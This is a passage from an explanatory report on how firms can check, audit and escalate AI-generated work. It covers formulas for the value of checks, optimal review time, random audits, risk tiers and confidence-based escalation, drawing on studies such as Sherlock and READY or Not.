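In general, a check helps only if it repairs more steps than it damages, which means (1 − p)cr must be greater than pfb. This gets harder as tools improve. Suppose a check has cr = 0.81 and fb = 0.01. When 95% of steps are right, it repairs about 4% of all steps and damages about 1%, so it is worthwhile. When 99% are right, it repairs 0.81% and damages 0.99%, so the firm would do better to switch it off or stop it from making automatic changes.

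The formula does not suit a gate that only stops work, like those in *Maat*. Such a gate repairs nothing, so r is zero, but it can still keep wrong outputs from reaching anyone. Suppose 95% of outputs are right, and the gate stops 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It releases 90.75% of all outputs, and 99.4% of those are right. Slightly more than half of the outputs it stops are also right. Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how quickly someone can deal with the stopped work.

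The formula also assumes that checks miss errors independently of one another, but Singh and Pawar's experiment showed that similar gates can miss the same errors. For example, ten copies of the quotation check would all pass the $371 million figure.

### How much one recalculation check contributed

Dastidar runs Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst, and used the formula to interpret a test of its product. The full system succeeded on 91.25% of 400 spreadsheet tasks, while its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 80.25% by itself. The instructions and other software around the model added 9.5 of the 11.0 percentage points gained, and a recalculation check added the remaining 1.5, or six tasks.

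After the main model edits and saves a workbook, an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. A small model that did not write the workbook then compares those values with the task. If it flags a problem, the main model tries to fix it and the check runs again, for two rounds at most. The small model's comparison can vary between runs, unlike the recalculation, which is deterministic.

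The check ran on 397 tasks, of which 40 had errors. It flagged 8 of the 40, a catch rate of 20%, and the main model fixed 6 of those 8, a fix rate of 75%. It raised no false alarms on the other 357 tasks. These rates are for whole tasks, each of which may involve many steps, so they can't be used in the formula for each step of a ten-step chain. The formula does work if each task is treated as a single step, and it then gives 363 correct tasks out of 397, made up of the 357 without errors and the 6 that were fixed.

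The vendor tested its own product, and the main result comes from a single run. The 80.25% comes from a public leaderboard that used a minimal prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one part of the system. A firm can still use error counts like these to decide whether to work on detection or repair. Catching and fixing the 32 missed errors would add up to 8 percentage points, while fixing the 2 that the system caught but failed to repair would add only 0.5. The check contributed little, which also suggests that improving a tool's instructions may be a better first step than adding a check after it.

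### Where to put expensive checks

Fixed rules cost very little to run, so the research firm can use them at every handoff. But Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that using an AI model to verify a single output could cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing it without verification, and take up to 28.9 times as long. Their system therefore verifies only selected steps.

*Sherlock* planted faults in more than 100 workflows to find the steps where errors do the most harm. It altered a step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then reran the later steps and measured how much the final answer changed. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the steps in between, those that combined several inputs were the most sensitive. *Sherlock* allocates its verification budget in that order.

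A trained selector then picks a type of AI check for each chosen step, such as asking a model to criticise its own answer or having several models debate it. The selector balances the expected gain in accuracy against the cost. While the check runs, later steps continue with the unverified output. If the check changes that output substantially, the system discards the later work and returns to the checked step.

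Verification raised accuracy by an average of 18.3%. It cost 26.0% less than with a rival method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Continuing to work while checks ran, instead of waiting for them, cut total time by up to 48.7%. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so the gains may be quite different with current models.

Giving priority to checking the last step seems to conflict with the evidence that early checks work better than a final one. But Ro and colleagues explain that later steps in their workflows could often correct earlier mistakes. The research firm's drafting tool cannot correct a figure because it never sees the filing. If the firm could afford only one expensive check, it should probably put it after extraction, and a second would go on the finished draft. The firm must also make sure that checks finish before the chain sends an email,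 since nobody can undo a sent email.

Extra checks can also take time without producing a result that people prefer. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested a coding system that gathered information before each phase and checked its plans afterwards, such as by confirming that the files they named existed. These additions raised an AI reviewer's average score from 3.51 to 3.66 out of 5, but also raised the average running time from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes. In a blind comparison on six tasks, people cast 19 votes for the version without the additions and 8 for the one with them, with 33 ties. Six tasks are too few to show that the additions made the code worse, but the result gives little reason to add them to routine work.

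### What fixed rules cannot judge

*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, lists the kinds of error AI makes when working with them. Rules can catch many of these errors, such as confusing millions with billions, using the wrong year or applying the wrong formula. The list also includes drawing conclusions that go further than the evidence supports, which no simple rule can catch.

The sentence that attributed the research firm's false margin to "higher input prices" is an example. Even with the correct figures, a program could confirm that costs rose by 5.2% but not why. It could require the drafting tool to cite a passage for every explanation, but someone would have to judge whether the passage supports it. A rule also could not determine whether the report leaves out something the client needs to know. Reddy and colleagues similarly exclude policies that require interpreting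 the law or resolving an ambiguity.

A report that has passed every check between the tools may look more thoroughly verified than it is, so the reviewer should receive a list of what those checks compared.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules also fail when the tools around them change, which can happen without notice. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same test requests to 59 published tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses even though their version numbers stayed the same. If an extraction tool started reporting figures in thousands instead of millions, a format check would still accept them.

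The research firm can guard against this by running a small set of old filings whose correct figures are known through the chain, both on a schedule and after every planned change. It should also send some deliberately wrong figures to each gate. A gate that never reports anything may be receiving clean data, but it may also be reading the wrong field or sitting behind an earlier gate that stops every bad output.

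New rules tend to accumulate. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded six weeks of mistakes by AI agents that edited a personal collection of documents and scripts. Each new check for outdated documentation targeted one form of the problem, and a different form appeared within one to nine days. Some fixes for the agents' own behaviour, however, were no longer necessary. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures on a newer model, the agent completed four of the tasks. In three of those, the old mistake did not recur even without its fix. In the fourth, an outdated count came back whenever the check was absent, and the check stopped it every time.

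This was one person's system, with only three runs per condition, so the results can't show how many of a firm's rules are obsolete. But the method is easy to copy. After a model upgrade, the research firm could switch each rule to warning mode in a test copy of the chain and rerun the cases that led to it. Rules that no longer catch anything can still raise false alarms, so the firm should consider removing them, except where a rare error would be very damaging.

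## How much checking an output is worth

Suppose one in ten of the research firm's reports still contains an error after passing every gate. How long a reviewer should spend on each report also depends on the consequences of an error and how hard it is to find. If the reader is a colleague, an error might lead to half an hour of confusion and a corrected file. If a client buys shares because the report wrongly showed revenue rising 11.1%, the same error might take ten hours of phone calls and rework to put right. A one-minute search for that error may be worthwhile when a one-hour search is not.

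The right depth of review therefore depends on how often outputs are wrong (q), how much damage a missed error later causes (D) and how long an error takes to find on average (κ). People already weigh these things informally. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, some people did not check AI output for unimportant tasks, and some thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI. Others checked less as they came to trust the tool.

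*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review a tool needs separately from its accuracy. Ahuja ran six document tasks from financial services through four AI models. When the tools gave only answers, about 96% of items were right, but a reviewer had to inspect everything to keep remaining errors below 1%, because nothing distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the tools also cited sources and stated their confidence, accuracy was about 95%, but the reviewer could skip half of the items. Remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

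### A model of checking

Lijo combines these quantities in a model that treats checking as a search, using a formula from US Navy research in the 1940s. If a report contains an error, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and time spent looking gives them no better idea of where it is. The chance that they have found it after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/κ),

where e is about 2.718. With κ at 5 minutes, the first five minutes of checking find 63% of errors, the next five find another 23%, and the five after that find only 9%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which contains a similar model, gives a practical reason for diminishing returns. Obvious errors turn up early, while deeper checking means recalculating, consulting outside sources or asking an expert.

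An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair but avoids the later cost D, so finding it saves D − R. At the start, each minute of checking has about a q/κ chance of finding an error, so it saves q(D − R)/κ minutes on average. That is more than the minute it takes only if

q > κ / (D − R).

As the reviewer keeps looking, the chance that the report contains an error they have missed gets smaller. They should stop when it falls to this threshold, because another minute would then save less than a minute. The best checking time is therefore

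t = κ ln(q / threshold),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, so the threshold is 5 / 590, or 0.85%. The other two rows below use the same κ and R with a much lower and a much higher D.

| Later cost of an escaped error (D) | Threshold | Best checking time if 10% of outputs are wrong | Best checking time if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | None | None |
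| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 23.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

A 10% error rate can justify 24 minutes of checking or none, depending on the stakes. When D is 30 minutes, the first minute of checking saves only 22 seconds on average, so the colleague may as well receive the report unchecked and ask about anything odd. A report with a 1% error rate and very high stakes warrants about as much checking as one with a 10% error rate and ordinary stakes.

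In the middle row, the best check at a 1% error rate takes 50 seconds and saves only about four seconds net. A firm this close to the threshold could reasonably skip the check.

D has to include other people's losses. A reviewer who has to send an apology and a new file after an error might count only the 30 minutes this takes, and would then rationally check nothing, even if the client loses ten hours.

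### Why better AI may not reduce escaped errors

The reviewer stops when the chance of an unfound error reaches a threshold that does not depend on q. This has an odd result, which the table shows for D = 600.

| Share of outputs with an error (q) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Outputs that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
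| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes a report, but clients receive just as many wrong reports. Clients benefit only when the error rate falls below the threshold and checking stops altogether.

This describes a reviewer who adjusts perfectly to the tool. If the firm kept the 12-minute check after the error rate fell to 1%, fewer than one report in a thousand would go out wrong. But according to the model, the extra checking would cost more than the errors it prevented. A firm that wants the higher quality anyway has to decide to keep the longer check, because reviewers under pressure will probably use the better tool to save time. The recruiters who spent less time on each résumé when they had better AI recommendations seem to have cut their time too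 much.

### Making errors easier to find

Reducing κ can improve both speed and quality. Suppose showing the page number and column heading beside each figure cuts it from 5 minutes to 2.5. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time then falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of reports that go out wrong falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. Counting checking, repairs and later losses, the average total falls from 18.3 minutes a report to 11.4. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer should spend longer than before, about two minutes, because each minute of checking now catches more errors.

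Lijo has not tested this prediction, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge AI answers to questions about science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong by design. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

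People with the full article averaged 45.8 seconds per correct judgement. Those with the paragraphs averaged 33.0 seconds, with no detectable difference in overall accuracy. Those with the AI explanation averaged 25.4 seconds, but they accepted 86.5% of the answers when about 70% were right. The averages imply that the AI explanation group caught roughly 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for people with the full article and 81% for those with the paragraphs.

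So a faster check does not necessarily mean errors are easier to find. The explanations saved time partly because they led people to accept the answer. The paragraphs did make checking easier, but people who had them also rejected more correct answers. The full text may have been better than the paragraphs for answers that drew on several parts of the article, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the firm's own reviewers might respond differently.

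### What overtrust costs

Suppose 10% of reports contain errors but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%. They check each report for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and spend less time on repairs because they find fewer errors. Altogether they save about 12 minutes a report. But 8.5% of reports go out with errors instead of 0.85%, and once the firm counts the later effects of those errors, it loses an average of 33.5 minutes on each report. A manager who looked only at review times would rate this reviewer the most efficient person on the team.

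In general, if a reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the average loss per output is

κ(m − 1 − ln m).

The formula also works when m is less than 1, which means the reviewer is too suspicious. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes a report, about a fifth as much as underestimating it tenfold, so when in doubt it is better to assume the tool is worse than it seems.

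The loss is small for modest mistakes in either direction. The firm loses 1.5 minutes a report if its estimate of the error rate is half the true rate, and 1.0 minute if its estimate is double. The same is true of mistakes about D − R, since the best checking time depends on q multiplied by D − R. The firm therefore needs only rough estimates, and it is unlikely to have better ones.

Lijo also weighs time saved against errors in an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants and GPT-4, an old model. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the AI handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes per answer but led to 13.9 more wrong answers per 100, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer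 took less than 6.8 / 0.139, or about 49 minutes. The consultants seem to have trusted GPT-4 too much, but they may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment did them no harm.

### Where the assumptions fail

The search formula assumes that there is always somewhere else to look, but someone who compares nine figures with a filing has found any mismatches after the ninth. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives a simpler rule for complete checks like this. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds the effort of checking divided by the damage from trusting a wrong answer. If a check takes 12 minutes and a wrong answer does 600 minutes' worth of damage, checking is worthwhile when more than 2% of reports are wrong. The paper also considers ignoring the AI's answer, which makes sense when checking takes too much effort and trusting is too risky.

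At the other extreme, some checks never find the error. The colleague who recalculated growth from the two figures in the draft would have got 11.1% however many times they repeated the calculation. For that check, κ is infinite, so no time spent on it is worthwhile.

Lijo's assumption that an output has at most one error is easier to relax. If each error takes equally long to find and does separate damage, the reviewer can replace q with the average number of errors per report. In practice, finding one error is often a reason to look harder for others. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would add to the cost of checking.

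A single error rate can be badly misleading when the tasks vary. In Ahuja's tests, the AI models were always right when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but only about 80% of the time when reconciling balances with a list of transactions. One model was right 93% of the time across all the tasks but 32% of the time on reconciliation. The format of the source data also affects the error rate. Thomson Reuters describes research in which giving AI machine-readable filing data almost eliminated errors of scale, such as mistaking thousands for millions.

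An average error rate can hide large differences between reports. Suppose half of the research firm's reports have an error rate of 0.5% and the other half have one of 19.5%. The overall rate is 10%, which suggests spending 12 minutes checking every report. With D at 600, the firm would do better to spend nearly 16 minutes on each report in the second group and none on the first, which would reduce the average total cost from 18.3 minutes to 12.8.

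D varies too. If nine in ten escaped errors each lose 30 minutes and the tenth loses 5,730, the average loss is 600 minutes. The reviewer should spend the first few minutes on the figures where an error could cause the largest loss. Averaging also makes a 1% chance of losing 100 hours equivalent to a certain loss of one hour, which a small firm with one important client might not accept.

### When one mistake repeats across many outputs

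The formula applies to one output at a time, but AI tools often make the same mistake repeatedly. According to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to identify recruits with law enforcement experience, who needed only a short online course. Officials told NBC News that the tool had wrongly included many people who lacked it. Futurism explains that the tool had approved any résumé containing the word "officer", which could include those of a mall security officer or someone who hoped to become an ICE officer. Most new applicants ended up on the short course.

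Suppose that in one week out of ten, a change in the layout of filings makes all 200 of the research firm's reports wrong, and the other nine weeks have no errors. The average error rate is still 10%, but a careful check of one report can reveal the problem in all of them. Because that check covers 200 reports, the best time to spend on it under the model rises to about 39 minutes. If the first report is clean, the other 199 need no check for this problem. Spending 12 minutes on every report would take 40 hours and mostly repeat the same work.

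This assumes that 200 errors cost 200 times as much as one. They might cost less than that if one email can correct them all, or far more if every client learns that the whole week's reports were wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other regulators and intended for large banks, recommends assessing the risk of models together as well as individually, because shared data or assumptions can make several fail at once. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the reasoning applies to any firm that uses one extraction tool for all its reports.

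### Random audits

A firm can stop checking when its error rate is below the threshold, but it can't know the error rate without checking. It can estimate it with random audits, which means choosing outputs by chance and checking them thoroughly. If a share q of all outputs is wrong, the chance that k random audits find no errors is

(1 − q)^k.

At q = 0.85%, the chance that every audit is clean falls to 5% after 352 audits, and at higher error rates it is lower. A firm with 352 clean audits in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below the threshold in Lijo's example. By an approximation called the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after k clean audits is about 3/k.

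Higher stakes require more audits. Not checking is justified after 11 clean audits when D is 30 minutes, but only after about 3,600 when D is 6,000 minutes. The 352 audits would take the research firm 70 hours at 12 minutes each, and a single error during them would raise the number needed to about 560.

A weaker guarantee may be good enough. With half as many clean audits, 176, the firm could be confident that the error rate is below 1.7%. If the rate were that high, skipping the check would lose the firm an average of 1.5 minutes a report, which it might accept to save 35 hours of auditing.

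The rule of three gives an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. Ten clean audits give a limit of 26%, even if the tool is nearly perfect. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the sample with what people already know. For example, if the firm's experience with similar reports were worth 200 clean audits, the firm would need only 152 more. But a firm that overvalues its past experience will again trust the tool too much.

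Audits also have to be more thorough than ordinary review. If they catch only 80% of errors, the firm needs about 440 clean audits instead of 352. Even the reference answers can be wrong. Ahuja found a mistake in one answer key, which meant that two models had lost marks for correct answers while a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake.

The result applies only to the kind of work in the sample. If the firm wants to stop checking reports on both banks and retailers, and thinks their error rates may differ, it needs 352 clean audits of each. Reports from a single week are weaker evidence than the same number spread over several months, because they may all share a filing layout that the tool happens to read correctly.

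A new AI model, a rewritten prompt or a different source can change the error rate, and audits from before the change do not show the new rate. The Federal Reserve says that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes. Such changes are a serious obstacle for small firms. If the research firm audited ten reports a week, it would need about 35 weeks to reach 352, and it would probably have changed a tool by then, so it may never collect enough evidence to stop checking client reports.

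Small samples can still reveal a sharp decline in accuracy. If a change raised the error rate to 10%, a random audit of 20 reports would have an 88% chance of including at least one wrong report. A firm that has stopped routine checking should continue auditing a few outputs every week, partly because some tools change without notice.

### From the formula to risk tiers

Since reviewers won't calculate how much checking each report needs, the firm can do it once for each broad type of work and give them a short list of risk tiers, each with a set depth of checking. The Federal Reserve's guidance takes this approach to banks' models. Models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes need more rigorous oversight, while a bank may only need to keep a record of an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

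*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes three tiers of code review by AI agents. Any change that touches security-sensitive files or more than 50 files gets a full review. Of the rest, a change is "trivial" if it has at most 10 lines and 20 files, "lite" if it has at most 100 lines and 20 files, and otherwise gets a full review. A trivial change gets two agents, a lite one four and a full review at least seven. The average costs were $0.20, $0.67 and $1.68 respectively.

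The number of lines changed is a rough guide to how likely an error is and how long it takes to find, but it is a poor measure of the damage the error could do. The rule for security files partly corrects for this, since a one-line change to a login system can be disastrous. Cloudflare reports the cost of each tier but not how many errors escaped review, so it is hard to tell whether the limits are set correctly.

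The research firm needs its own estimates. It can measure κ by timing reviewers as they look for planted errors. If they find 12 of 20 within five minutes, κ is about 5.5 minutes. Myers (2026), in *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, suggests estimating how long it takes to verify a hard case before automating any task, because a polished demonstration makes checking look easier than it is. Myers owns a company that helps businesses adopt AI, but this advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow.

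Suppose audits show that about 2% of reports on familiar kinds of filing contain an error, and the firm cautiously assumes 10% for anything new. If κ is 5 minutes and R is 10, the firm could use these tiers.

| Type of report | Later cost (D) | Error rate (q) | Check for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes for colleagues | 30 minutes | 10% | None, apart from random audits |
| Client report, familiar filing | 600 minutes | 2% | 4 minutes |
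| Client report, new kind of filing or recently changed tool | 600 minutes | 10% | 12 minutes |
| Report that a client will publish | 6,000 minutes | 2% | 16 minutes |

If 150 of the 200 weekly reports were in the second row, 40 in the third and 10 in the fourth, checking them would take about 21 hours, close to the 20 hours the firm has. The times do not need to be exact, because checking for two minutes too long or too short results in a net loss of less than half a minute per report.

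The firm also needs a rule for moving work between tiers. When a tool changes, the reports that depend on it should move to the third row. They can return to the second once thorough checks suggest an error rate of around 2%, such as four errors in 200 reports. Justifying that return takes much less evidence than justifying an end to checks, and most of the evidence can come from reviews the firm is already doing.

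## Choosing which outputs go to a person

Under the research firm's tiers, a reviewer spends four minutes on each of the 150 weekly client reports on familiar filings, although only about three contain an error. If the firm could tell which reports were likely to be wrong, the reviewer could spend those ten hours on far fewer of them. Escalation means sending an output to a person because of a rule, score or failed check. If a firm reviews only what it escalates, an error that doesn't trigger escalation reaches the client unreviewed.

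### What can trigger escalation

| Trigger | Example at the research firm | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Category of task | The firm's first report on a bank | Errors in familiar kinds of report |
| Failed check | Revenue minus cost of sales does not equal gross profit | Errors that no rule covers |
| Low confidence | The extraction tool rates a figure 60% likely to be right | Errors the tool is confident about |
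| Disagreement between models | Two extraction tools return different revenue figures | Errors that both tools make |
| Irreversible action | Emailing a report to a client | Errors in notes that stay inside the firm |

A firm can apply the category and irreversibility triggers without knowing anything about the particular output. They still send confidently stated errors to a person, but they also send a lot of correct work. A failed check is a more selective trigger and gives the reviewer somewhere to start. In the cost example, the reviewer would know to look first at revenue, cost of sales and gross profit.

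*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set limit. Under this rule, the research firm would have to send every client report to a person, because each one ends in an email that cannot be recalled once sent. That person would soon be approving reports unread. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes a narrower rule, under which people review only what is contested, crosses a boundary of authority, or poses a consequential risk. The firm might therefore require approval for reports that a client will publish and let its gates release the rest.

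*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with the automation tool n8n and found that they mostly feed a model's output directly into actions without explicit human involvement.

Each new trigger adds to the reviewer's load. If five triggers each flag 10% of outputs independently, together they flag 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. For the research firm, that is 82 reports a week, which would take more than 16 hours to review at 12 minutes each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting every escalation rate into an expected number of cases before adopting it, because a percentage doesn't show whether anyone has time for the work.

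### When a model decides which rules need judgement

Someone also has to decide which questions a program can settle and which need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If an AI model wrongly decides that a fixed check is enough, the program may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict without sending any to a person.

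Rhodes asked four models to classify 832 conditions of this kind. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed about regulatory text. Of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o wrongly assigned 1% to a fixed check, while Llama 3.1 70B wrongly assigned 37%. On the operating rules of a deployed credit agent, all four models made this mistake at rates from 29% to 71%, and GPT-4o had the highest rate.

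The highest rate represents only 17 of 24 conditions, and an AI model supplied the reference labels. Still, a newer model that Rhodes added later did no better, with an error rate of 92% on the same rules. Rhodes recommends accepting a fixed check only if several models agree that it is enough and it then passes practical tests, such as whether it responds correctly when someone changes the data it reads. This mainly helps firms whose agents must apply thousands of rules written by others. The research firm has few enough rules for the analyst to sort them once by hand.

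### Confidence and the chance of being right

Many AI tools can attach a confidence figure to an answer, which gives organisations a convenient way to choose which answers go to a person. How well this works depends mostly on whether wrong answers receive lower figures than right ones. It depends less on calibration, which means that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A tool that gave 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 98% would send a person all the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because if a tool gave every answer 90% and was right 90% of the time, no threshold could separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

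The extraction tool might report 98% confidence in the research firm's original mistake, because the $371 million is printed clearly in the revenue row. If the firm sends only figures below 90% to a reviewer, the report goes to the client without anyone reading it, however careful the firm's reviewers are.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how often this happens with questions about company filings. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions, and Wang resampled each answer eight times to see whether it changed. Even when all eight resamples agreed with the original answer, that answer was wrong in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the model.

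For Qwen3-8B, one of these models, escalating every answer with any disagreement would send people about 18% of answers and catch fewer than 40% of the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same rule would catch about 86% of errors but would escalate 64% of answers. Current commercial models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors won't necessarily come with more disagreement.

Wang got a better signal by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activity while they answered. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen's answers, they would catch 45% of the errors by using the classifier to choose which answers to check, compared with 37% by using the model's judgement of its own answers and 20% by choosing at random. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect signal would have caught only two-thirds of the errors. The method needs access to a model's internals, which rules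 out most commercial tools, and it worked less well on a different set of financial questions.

*VERDI* (2026) avoids that restriction by deriving a confidence score from an AI reviewer's written output. In three tests, this method flagged 17% to 23% of the reviewer's verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. That is much better, but it still missed 12% to 29% of the errors.

### What disagreement between models misses

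Sending an output to a person when two models disagree avoids relying on either model's confidence, but it misses any error that both models make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at the 12 errors that one AI judge made most confidently on one test set. On 10 of them, all five judges gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have sent those errors to a person.

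*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a small study, shows how a trigger can look good because it raises few false alarms, yet miss most errors. An AI agent investigated 60 cases that a separate classifier had already scored. A case went to a person if the agent contradicted a confident classifier. This rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. But the agent was also wrong about 19 of the other 58. The researchers designed the rule after seeing these cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

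Different prompts for the same model provide even less independence. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human label on 191 of these. Some of the labels are debatable, since a question about a women's refuge could belong under crime or social welfare. Even so, agreement between the set-ups was not enough to establish that an answer was right.

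### The reliability of the whole system

A firm that escalates some outputs needs to know how often the final result is right, including the work that nobody reviewed. The share of all outputs that end up correct is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs) + (share reviewed × share of reviewed outputs that end up correct).

Suppose the firm accepts 70% of outputs automatically and 85% of those are correct. People review the other 30%, and 90% of those end up correct. Overall, 86.5% of outputs are correct (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.90). If only 80% of reviewed outputs end up correct, the overall figure falls to 83.5%.

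The 80% is the share of escalated outputs that are right after review. It differs from a reviewer's catch rate because some of those outputs were right to begin with. If the AI is right 80% of the time overall, about 68% of the outputs it escalates in this example were already correct. Reviewers who raise that share to 90% add 6.5 percentage points to the whole system's accuracy, and those who raise it to 80% add 3.5. If reviewers spoiled so much correct work that only 60% of escalated outputs ended up right, the firm would get more accurate results without them.

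Reviewing more outputs does not always improve accuracy. If reviewers get 80% right whatever they receive, reviewing every output gives 80% accuracy, which is worse than the 83.5% from reviewing 30% of outputs. In practice, reviewers would probably do better on the easier cases that full review would add.

### Two equally accurate agents that need different amounts of review

In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues used this arithmetic to compare 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered yes, no, or that it could not tell, either because data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. It also gave its confidence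 as a percentage.

Chatrath and colleagues split the cases at random into two sets of 375. They used one set to choose a confidence threshold for each system. The system would accept any verdict at or above the threshold and send the rest to a person. They looked for the threshold that needed the least review while making at least 81% of final verdicts correct, five points above the target of 76%. They then tested the same threshold on the other set. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its share of correct final verdicts was at least 76%.

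This separation matters because a threshold can suit the cases used to choose it better than it suits new ones. In tests by Chatrath and colleagues across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it. GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target even with the margin. It sent only 10.9% of the new cases to people, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%.

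OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the cases used to choose thresholds, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the new cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, which is 78 reviews versus 59 for every 200 audits.

The difference comes from how well their confidence figures separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 gave the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Sonnet 5 could therefore accept more verdicts before too many errors got through.

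The size of the gap is less certain. Systems often report confidence in a few round numbers, so the available thresholds may give either too little review or more than is needed. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed 61.9% review against MiniMax's 33.9% because no available threshold came closer to the target. The results for individual verdicts also imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of the new cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%, so the two were no longer equally accurate. When Chatrath and colleagues also required a sound audit process, the gap narrowed, with the two systems needing 41.6% and 46.9% review.

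Confidence also varied much less than accuracy did between types of verdict. These are averages for all 16 systems on the new cases.

| Agent's verdict | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| No | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Cannot tell, data missing | 83.9% | 54.4% |
| Cannot tell, medically ambiguous | 79.7% | 33.6% |

The agents' confidence was about the same for "no" and "yes" answers, but the "no" answers were wrong more than twice as often. The Gemini models' confidence scores were 100% in up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold could separate right verdicts from wrong ones in those cases.

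A category trigger can supply some of the missing information. Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every "cannot tell" verdict to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. The rule required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The rule might not work where "cannot tell" is usually the right answer. The research firm could check its own audits for similar patterns, such as a tool that makes more mistakes when it reports that a figure is missing.

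### How good the reviewers have to be

Nobody reviewed the escalated cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of them would end up correct, whichever cases the agent escalated, and then repeated the analysis with other percentages.

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end correct | Average review, all systems and targets | Sonnet 5 at the 76% target | GPT-5.4 at the 76% target |
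|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

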